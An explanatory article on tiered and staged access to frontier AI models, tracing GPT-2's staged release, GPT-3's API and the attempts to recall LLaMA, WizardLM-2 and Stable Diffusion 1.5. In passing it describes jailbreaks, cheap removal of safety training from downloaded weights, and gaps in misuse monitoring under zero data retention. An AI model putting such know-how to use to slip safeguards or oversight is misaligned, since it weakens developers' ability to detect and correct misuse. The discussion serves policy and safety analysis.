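# Tiered and staged access to frontier AI models, and the difficulty of withdrawing it

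## How outsiders get access to a model, and what taking it back involves

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rarely offer them to everyone on the same terms. Most people use a model through a chat website or phone app, while businesses connect their own software to it. Some researchers and vetted professionals get versions that refuse fewer requests, and some developers publish the model itself for anyone to download. Developers also withdraw access, for reasons including abuse by a customer, a security flaw, a legal order or the cost of keeping an old version running. How easily they can do so depends largely on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer.

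A hypothetical company sells software to hospitals. In January it starts work on a tool that drafts discharge letters, the summaries a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor. One hospital starts using the tool in April, and by December thirty hospitals use it, each producing about fifty letters a day. What the company could lose in December, and how suddenly, depends on the kind of model access it chose in January.

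### The ladder of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides a similar range into seven steps. Five levels of access matter for withdrawal.

A chat product leaves the most control with the provider. Users can usually do little more than type requests and read answers. The provider chooses which model replies and adds safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag or block risky requests and answers. People get past safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts worded so that the model complies anyway. Because every conversation runs on the provider's computers, the provider can roll out a fix to all users at once.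 It can also close an account or the whole product. In January, the hospital company's engineers are only pasting made-up patient notes into a chat window, so losing the product would set them back an afternoon.

An API (application programming interface) carries requests from a customer's software to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The hospital company moves to one in February because its tool has to send notes and receive letters without anyone typing. Chat products and APIs together make up hosted access, in which the provider runs the model and can switch it off. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) includes among an API provider's powers monitoring traffic, capping a customer's use, checking who the customer is and blocking them at any time. The provider can also change the model behind the interface without notice, so the hospital company may find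 out only when its letters start to read differently.

How much the provider sees depends partly on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain API prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request, except for images of suspected child abuse. This is useful to a company that handles patients' notes, for example, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to detect misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks show only across several interactions, while its checks for these customers looked at each interaction alone. In August 2026 it previewed an automated system that compares related interactions and gives its staff only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI also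 reserves the right, after written notice, to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, so a customer can lose zero retention on a model without losing access to the model itself.

Some APIs also offer fine-tuning, which lets a customer train the model further on its own examples. The hospital company might supply several thousand old letters so that the model writes drafts in each hospital's house style. The tuned version still runs on the provider's computers and the provider can still block it, but can be less sure how it will behave. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override safety training even when the customer means no harm. Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can at least detect a customer who strips out safeguards this way and revoke the tuned version. A tuned version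 also depends on its base model, and OpenAI shuts both down on the same schedule.

Some users need answers that the ordinary filters block. A security firm testing a client's network, for example, may need the same attack code that a criminal would want. A trusted access programme gives such users a tier with fewer safeguards, once the provider has checked their identity and purpose. An August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* announces two tiers of a programme called Daybreak for approved defenders. The first, Daybreak Blue, covers most defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. The provider can cut off access as it can for any API, and it knows more about who is asking. But it has given up some of the automatic refusals, so the user may already have the answer by the time the provider revokes access. The hospital company would seldom need this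 tier, unless its own security staff wanted to attack the letter tool to find its weaknesses before somebody else did.

At the last level of access, the user gets a copy of the weights. If anyone may download them, the model is called open-weight. The holder can run the model offline, fine-tune it, build it into other software and pass it on. Hardware limits who can run the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, though a company can rent machines instead. Having the weights appeals to the hospital company because it can keep patients' notes on its own servers, and nobody else can change the model it uses.

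The developer can neither monitor that copy nor shut it down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats public release of the weights as the critical boundary, after which developers can no longer update filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. Most of the safeguards are also not in the weights. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, regard safety measures as a property of the whole system built around a model, including its interface, filters and logs, and a download need not include any of these. Safety training is in the weights, but it can be removed at little cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A developer can limit downloads to approved people, but Solaiman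 judged such limits unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles.

### Staged release and tiered access

Staged release widens access over time, by model size, group of users or feature. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Tiered access gives different groups different capabilities or safeguards at the same time. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) sketches an example in which a government safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers get fine-tuning through an API, and the public gets a chat window. If the weights stay with the developer throughout, both methods are forms of structured access, the researcher Toby Shevlane's term for letting people use a model through controlled arrangements instead of handing it over.

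The hospital company could face either kind of release. In a staged release, it waits its turn and expects everyone else to get access later. In a tiered one, it may never get the access a biology laboratory gets. If the provider has second thoughts, halting a staged release disappoints people who were still waiting, while moving a customer down a tier takes away something already in use.

Who should set the tiers is disputed. Toh and Jain distinguish limits on how capable a model may become from rules about who may obtain a given capability, and they want public bodies to administer the rules about access. Developers have mostly set those rules themselves, and in 2024 Kembery and Reed found their methods ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

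### Forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal here means any later reduction of access, from blocking one user to switching a model off for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options for a hosted model into limits on who can use it, how often, with which capabilities or features, and for what purposes, with full shutdown as the last resort. The table regroups these options and adds planned retirement and attempts to recall weights.

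| Form of withdrawal | What the provider does | Effect on the hospital company |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a user | Closes an account or refuses a group of customers | The tool stops, and other customers notice nothing |
| Limiting a rate or feature | Caps requests per hour, or removes a function such as fine-tuning | Letters queue at busy times, or new hospitals cannot have their own house style |
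| Adding a filter | Blocks certain requests or answers | Most letters pass, but some that mention overdoses or poisons may not |
| Retiring a version | Announces an end date, usually with a replacement | The company has time to move and retest |
| Switching off a model | Ends access for everyone, with or without notice | Doctors write letters by hand until the company finds a substitute |
| Trying to recall weights | Removes the official download and asks other sites to do the same | A copy already on the company's servers keeps working |

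The narrower measures are partly meant to spare customers who aren't involved in the problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider with a list of approved customers can keep serving them while cutting off everybody else. A hospital would want its supplier to have secured this option in advance. Narrower measures can also be gradual. OpenAI gave notice of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. According to an email quoted in a post on the company's forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already tuned will keep working until the base model retires.

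Retirement is the planned and announced end of a model version's availability. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.1 would shut down on 1 April 2027 and recommended GPT-6 Sol in its place. If the hospital company had begun building on GPT-5.1 in January 2026, it would have learned in October, while new hospitals were still signing up, that it had six months to move them all to another model.

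Recalling a model's weights makes them harder to get but does not remove every copy. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot make people who already have the weights install it.

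### Copies, dependence and what users keep

The most obvious obstacle to withdrawing a model is that others may hold copies of it. With hosted access, the hospital company has none. But suppose it downloaded an open-weight model to one server in January. By December, each of the thirty hospitals may run its own copy, with more in backups and an altered version on a contractor's machine. To get them back, the developer would have to find everyone who has a copy and get them to cooperate. Toh and Jain describe how people modify such copies, upload them and modify them again until the original developer has no idea what is in circulation.

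Even if a developer keeps its own weights private, rivals may publish models with similar capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate that the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, a hacking capability that a provider withdraws in January could be available for download in another company's model by the end of the year.

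Customers also become dependent on a model under hosted access. This dependence can be measured by the switching cost, which is what a customer must spend or lose to replace one model with another. In January the hospital company would have to rewrite a few prompts to switch. In April it would have to repeat its tests with one hospital. By December a switch would affect thirty contracts, 1,500 letters a day, software adjusted to one model's behavior, and hospitals that have moved their typists to other work. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make alternatives harder to adopt later than they would have been at the start.

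Dependence on a model also makes it harder for the provider to withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow as more people use a model and put it to more sensitive uses, so that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators press the provider to keep it available. They contrast this with Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's withdrawal of Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many products relied on either. They warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. The hospital company that has downloaded the weights can keep producing letters whatever the developer decides, but for the same reason the developer cannot stop someone from misusing a downloaded copy.

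The remaining obstacle is whatever users have learned or saved. A provider can withhold material that is still on its own machines. OpenAI shut down its video API on 24 September 2026, and its documentation doesn't guarantee that customers can download their videos afterwards. But a provider can't take back files that customers have already saved. If the hospital company grows steadily from April, nearly 200,000 letters will be in patients' records by December. Its engineers will also know which instructions produce a good letter. The stored pairs of notes and letters could also be used for distillation, the training of a "student" model to imitate a stronger one's outputs, so some of the model's skill might remain available after the account closes.

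Withdrawing access to a model does not remove the outputs a user already has. This is harmless, even welcome, for a company that uses the model to write discharge letters. It is a problem when a user has spent an afternoon obtaining a working attack on hospital networks. That user barely depends on the model and does not hold its weights, but still has the attack if the provider blocks the account the next morning.

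### Learning from use while use spreads

Some dangers show only in use, which complicates the case for opening access slowly. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons: methods for testing models before release are immature, the range of possible uses is too broad to cover, some failures arise only when a model interacts with other systems, and users discover ways to get more out of a model long after its release. Kembery and Reed suggest that, where the evidence is unclear, a developer should first run the model for a sustained period behind a closely monitored API to see what a group of users does with it. They also list drawbacks of holding back, including delayed safety research and useful applications that nobody builds. Solaiman and colleagues, however, observe that widening access changes how well a provider can manage risks and intervene.

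In the hospital company's case, wider deployment would expose rare errors sooner but make withdrawing the model more disruptive. Suppose the model invents a drug dose in one letter out of every hundred thousand. A single pilot hospital producing fifty letters a day would wait about five and a half years on average for the first such letter, while thirty hospitals at the same rate would produce one in a little over two months. Under zero data retention, the provider might hear of it only if the company chose to report it, and by then switching off the model would stop the letters in all thirty hospitals.

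## 2019 to 2022: from GPT-2's staged release to access through an API

In 2019, AI researchers usually published the models they trained. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text, but it withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. GPT-2 could continue a news story for several paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), lists fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing among the possible misuses. OpenAI promised that in six months it would publicly discuss its decision to withhold the model.

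Other researchers disagreed about whether this was necessary. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

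### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by their number of parameters, or weights. The larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI thought they were more open to misuse. In May it announced that it would release the models in stages. It published the last of the four on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

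| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a template for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

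Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases were meant to give OpenAI time to watch how people used a smaller model before deciding whether to release a larger one. The gaps were also meant to give other researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to learn to be more suspicious of what it read. Before the May release, OpenAI also considered how soon somebody else was likely to publish a similar model.

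Four outside partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on text from fine-tuned versions.

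OpenAI gave these partners a copy of the model, an interface for generating text with it, or both. Its standard agreement allowed only approved research and required an update every four weeks. Partners had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could forbid publication, though only on safety grounds. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. OpenAI could then cut off a partner's access to the interface, but it had to trust any partner with a copy to stop using the model.

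### Credibility, detection and misuse

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two kinds of test. In the earlier one, people picked out GPT-2's most readable continuations of a *New York Times* story. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real articles from the newspaper.

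The later test dropped human selection because a large spam or propaganda operation would probably not check every text by hand. Each version generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and software cleaned up the results. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

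One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model was that it was only slightly more convincing than the next-largest version, which OpenAI had published in August. But the full model was clearly more convincing than the version released in May. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can make a large change through a series of small ones.

Detection looked better in tests than it would have been in practice. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. Fine-tuning also made text harder to detect. The accuracy of one simpler method fell from 83–85% to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

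OpenAI found little sign of misuse. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, where they saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with limited technical skill. This talk had declined by mid-May. The Middlebury researchers showed that the model could be misused. After they fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, it wrote propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments could be using GPT-2 without being detected. OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies, so it could look for misuse only where people discussed it in public.

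### How long one developer's restraint lasted

OpenAI said from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. It hoped that holding back the weights would limit how many did so at first and leave time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Some other developers were also cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, their model for generating news stories. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 in about a week and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy was also much worse than the original. Leahy reported in *Addendum* that GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy about 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a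 passage, where lower scores are better. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but small differences in the training set-up had made his model worse.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded in replicating GPT-2 and published the weights in August 2019, soon after OpenAI's third stage and more than two months before its last. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. They had adapted the code behind GROVER, whose developers had been careful with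 their own largest models.

The students also published the dataset they had built to imitate OpenAI's. Interest in it surged once chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI's restraint kept a model of this size and quality from the public for about six months, until a group that disagreed with the policy had trained its own. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI still completed its last stage, saying it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Training costs kept falling, and Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how by 2024 anyone could train an equivalent of the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half on rented hardware.

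### GPT-3 and the waiting list

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next language model, GPT-3. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API to a limited group of customers in a private beta. The beta was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Everyone else could apply for access and wait.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would help to pay for its research, and most organisations could not afford to run models of this size themselves. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a model it had already published. OpenAI could start with a few users and admit more as it learned, so it did not have to decide in advance how dangerous GPT-3 was. But there was also a commercial reason to choose an API, so the decision is little evidence of how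 much revenue OpenAI would have given up for safety.

Developers admitted to the beta still needed OpenAI's approval before launching each application publicly. OpenAI considered how risky the application was, who would use it, how its makers would deal with misuse and how freely users could generate text. A tool with a narrow purpose was easier to approve than one that would write anything. OpenAI could also cut off an application after launch, for example if people used it for harassment, deception or spam, or if its makers had done too little to prevent such uses.

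Use grew quickly even with these limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model after nine months, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it served, saying that better safeguards had made this possible. These included a free content filter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021). Anyone in those countries could now experiment with GPT-3, but OpenAI could still review applications before launch, and developers might still need its approval to offer a product to the public.

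OpenAI also learned far more about misuse through the API than it had by watching forums. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI's early safeguards had concentrated on political disinformation, but the company also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to prevent long misleading articles, until a trial with longer texts showed that the limit had little effect on violations.

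### Shevlane's case for structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made a general argument for this practice. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work when it runs on a suitable computer. Researchers debating publication had mostly asked which information to share, but Shevlane thought they should ask how people could use the tool without receiving the file.

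Sharing only part of the information seldom works, because someone who knows enough to use a model for good purposes usually knows enough to use it for bad ones. Microsoft researchers met this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

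The developer also cannot recall what it has shared or stop recipients from passing it on. Shevlane considers this serious because nobody can reliably forecast a model's effects. A model that is harmless at release may become dangerous when somebody combines it with later technology or more people learn to misuse it.

Structured access avoids this by letting people use the model while the developer keeps the file. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures, such as checking a customer's identity. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since they could otherwise remove the use controls. With both in place, the developer can change the rules later or withdraw a capability that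 proves harmful.

Shevlane classes the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because OpenAI gave out complete copies that anyone could modify. Restricting model size was also a crude way to limit danger, since the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane considers some ways of controlling a model on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights or issuing a software licence that expires, but regards them as less secure than keeping the model in the cloud.

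The argument shows that the developer of a hosted model is technically able to withdraw it, but is less informative about the consequences. By March 2021, switching off GPT-3 would have broken more than 300 products, including some that OpenAI itself had reviewed and approved.

### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on OpenAI's 2019 report, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and there set out a gradient of six release options: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A downloadable release includes the model's weights but may not include its training data, while a fully open release includes everything. The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the system and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks.

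At each of these levels, developers can also make access public or gate it by limiting it to selected people. They can gate an API, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-3's, or a download, though gating a download is less reliable.

Solaiman placed prominent models from 2018 to 2022 on the gradient and found that developers had increasingly restricted their language models since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, and large companies tended to keep their most powerful models closed. The most open releases came from groups founded to release models openly, such as the volunteer collective EleutherAI.

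A staged release moves a model from one level of access to another over time, and GPT-2's ended with a public download. The image model Stable Diffusion was meant to be available only as a hosted model at first, but somebody leaked its weights after 12 days.

### Concentrated power and outside scrutiny

Critics object that structured access gives too much power to the company that owns the model. Solaiman warns that a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, would decide what people elsewhere can do with AI, and that what counts as harmful content varies between cultures. OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 gave the critics some evidence. In September 2020, it licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while tens of thousands of others had applied to use the API (OpenAI, 2020).

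Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children and leave the shops to check customers' ages. Publishing a model would not give the public this kind of say, because each user could run the model but would have no power over how others used it. Shevlane also argues that wide distribution would not necessarily help the weak, since an employer can use AI to monitor staff but employees can hardly use it to monitor their employer.

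These are reasonable answers to the claim that publishing a model spreads power. They are a weaker defence of what companies were doing, because they depend on outside institutions. For GPT-3, OpenAI itself wrote the rules, reviewed the applications and decided whom to cut off.

API access also limits scrutiny. Outsiders can send requests and study the answers, but they usually cannot examine the weights or the training data. They can still learn some things a company has not disclosed. EleutherAI, for example, used test results from the API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models. A company can also choose who studies its models. In 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme, but it began with a very small number and gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

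Shevlane suggests that approved researchers could examine a model more deeply on the developer's computers, or send the developer an analysis tool to run and get back the results. This would open up more of the model without giving away the weights, but it would not help critics whom the developer declined to approve or who feared losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposes a neutral "staged release board". The board, rather than the developer, would decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without risking their own access.

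### When each model barely exceeds the last

Sceptics on internet forums later raised another objection to staged release. By then most of the leading closed models reached users only through chat products and APIs, and the term had become vaguer. It could mean admitting a few users first, or launching without fine-tuning and without scaffolding, the extra software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The sceptics said that new models seldom did much more than existing ones, so introducing them gradually made little difference, and that a developer that tested its models thoroughly and monitored their use well would gain almost nothing from it.

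This objection fits the last stage of GPT-2's release quite well. Holding back the full model until November 2019 prevented little, because its text was barely more credible than that of the version already available, and a rival copy had been public for more than two months.

But the sceptics accepted that staging would matter more in some circumstances. If a developer's tests were poor, a small first group of users might reveal a problem before millions could exploit it, and the sceptics doubted that any developer was yet doing everything else well. A small improvement could also be dangerous if it made a model able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Others in the discussion pointed out that staging also means not publishing the weights immediately, which keeps withdrawal possible however small the improvement.

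Larger jumps in capability in 2026 weakened the objection's main premise. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. When a model is that far ahead, early access can give defenders months to repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. How many months they get also depends on what other developers release, as OpenAI found when two students published their own version of GPT-2.

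## 2022 to 2026: released weights and attempts to recall them

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, but other developers continued to release weights, and some later tried to recall them. To use a weight file, a program loads its numbers into a computer's memory and combines them with the user's request through many multiplications and additions. No step requires an internet connection or the developer's permission. If the developer builds a licence check into the accompanying software, the user can delete the check or run the weights with another program.

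A developer can't remotely delete copies of a released model from other people's machines. It can only get download pages taken down, ask people to stop using the model, or threaten to sue those who continue.

### Meta's three releases

In May 2022 Meta published OPT, a family of language models meant to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) complained that outsiders could pay to send requests to models such as GPT-3 but could not examine the weights, which made problems such as bias hard to study. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. It gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups or company laboratories who applied for it. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B filled about 350 gigabytes. Few people could have used a leaked copy, because just holding the model took at least five of the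 80-gigabyte chips that Meta had trained it on.

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, its model for scientific text, both as a public web demo and as downloadable weights. Academics soon found that the demo invented research papers and attributed them to real scientists. Vice reported that it also returned nothing for searches such as "racism" and "AIDS". Meta took the demo down after three days but told researchers they could still have the models. Hugging Face (2022) disabled the box on its site for trying Galactica but left the files in place. Later that month, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code. In July 2026, the page for the largest version, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, still showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

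Closing the Galactica demo removed the version that people without technical skills could use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that nobody could now have fun "by casually misusing it". The remaining users had to download and run the model themselves, and the page warned them not to build products on it without safeguards. Meta never tried to withdraw the weights, so the case shows how easily a company can close a demo but not whether it can recall a released model.

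Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the model on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta approved researchers case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use. It had kept the models small so that researchers without large computing budgets could run them. The smallest took up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming computer. Their size made the models just as convenient for people Meta had not approved.

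On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan, and the model spread quickly, according to CyberScoop. It spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to each other. No central site stored the file, so Meta could not stop this by contacting a single website. One person asked Meta to add the BitTorrent link to its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

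Meta tried to have LLaMA removed from hosting sites. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice accusing a project called llama-dl of hosting the model or helping people download it. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of other users' linked copies of the project and believed that all or most of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. These were not necessarily copies of LLaMA, since a project can help people download a model without containing the weights. Meta also complained to Hugging Face about a LLaMA page there. A Hugging Face staff member put a warning on the page and asked both sides to explain themselves in public while the company investigated (osanseviero, *Legal issue(s)*).

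The notices made LLaMA a little harder to find and put Meta's objection on record. This mattered in June, when US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley demanded an explanation. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), they argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers it had approved, whether it had sent takedown notices and whether it had considered an API instead. The notices also gave businesses a reason to avoid the leaked files, since building a product on them risked a lawsuit, but fraudsters had much less to fear from a noncommercial licence. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for general download, and access to the first LLaMA soon mattered much less.

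### WizardLM-2: a few hours online

In April 2024 the WizardLM team at Microsoft Research Asia announced three language models, called WizardLM-2, and began to publish the weights. The team described the largest as the best open model in its own tests of complex tasks. Microsoft deleted the release from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had missed a required test for abusive or offensive output.

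By then several people had downloaded the models and uploaded them again, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had already put the largest one on its servers. It kept offering the model as an experimental service and published its own toxicity test. Ten days after the deletion, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) listed several copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asked anyone with other copies on a hard disk to upload them.

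The deletion did little to make WizardLM-2 harder to get. Microsoft stopped distributing a model that had not passed its own checks, which left companies such as OctoAI responsible for offering it. The deletion also removed the official version that people could have used to check copies. ethanc8 had not verified that the copies on the list matched the originals, and warned readers to be careful. Anyone who downloaded one could not easily tell whether its uploader had altered it, and had no official page to watch for a corrected version.

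OctoAI could still have switched off its own service, as any provider of hosted access can. Microsoft could only have asked it to.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: two attempts

The first attempt to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, came soon after its release in October 2022. Runway, a New York company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published this version on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c marked the page as disputed and invited both companies to respond in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and cited the model's open licence. Stability AI then dropped its request.

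A commenter in the same discussion quoted Stable Diffusion's licence, which gave every user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy the model and pass it on. Meta could claim that people who shared LLaMA were breaking its terms, but a developer that publishes under a licence like Stable Diffusion's gives up most of that argument.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published by the Stanford researcher David Thiel in December 2023, prompted the second attempt. Thiel had compared LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and captions, with databases of known child sexual abuse material and found hundreds of matches. Developers had used LAION's data to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The organisation behind LAION took the dataset offline at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, after deleting more than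 2,000 links.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. As Basdevant and colleagues explain, there seems to be no easy way to remove one piece of training data from a finished model without retraining it. Thiel therefore wanted to make the older versions of the model hard to find, since nobody could delete every copy. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," Thiel told Fortune (2023).

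Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, anyone could easily download the model until that day, and Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so it is unclear how much Harris's question influenced the removal.

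Users put the model back on the same website. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a match means the two files are identical. Another user, flishh, was still offering a copy in August 2026 (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). A website could block every upload with the original hash, but changing a single number in the file would produce a new hash.

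Runway's removal of the model did at least end the company's own part in supplying something people were using to make abusive images. Supplying it was becoming more of a legal risk. In the same week, French authorities charged the founder of the messaging app Telegram partly over such material, and Harris took the arrest as a sign that founders could be held personally responsible. Links to Runway's page also stopped working, and software that fetched the model from there failed unless it had kept its own copy. This mostly inconvenienced people who had been using the model openly, since anyone determined to misuse it could still find a copy by searching for its name.

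### Two answers to irreversibility

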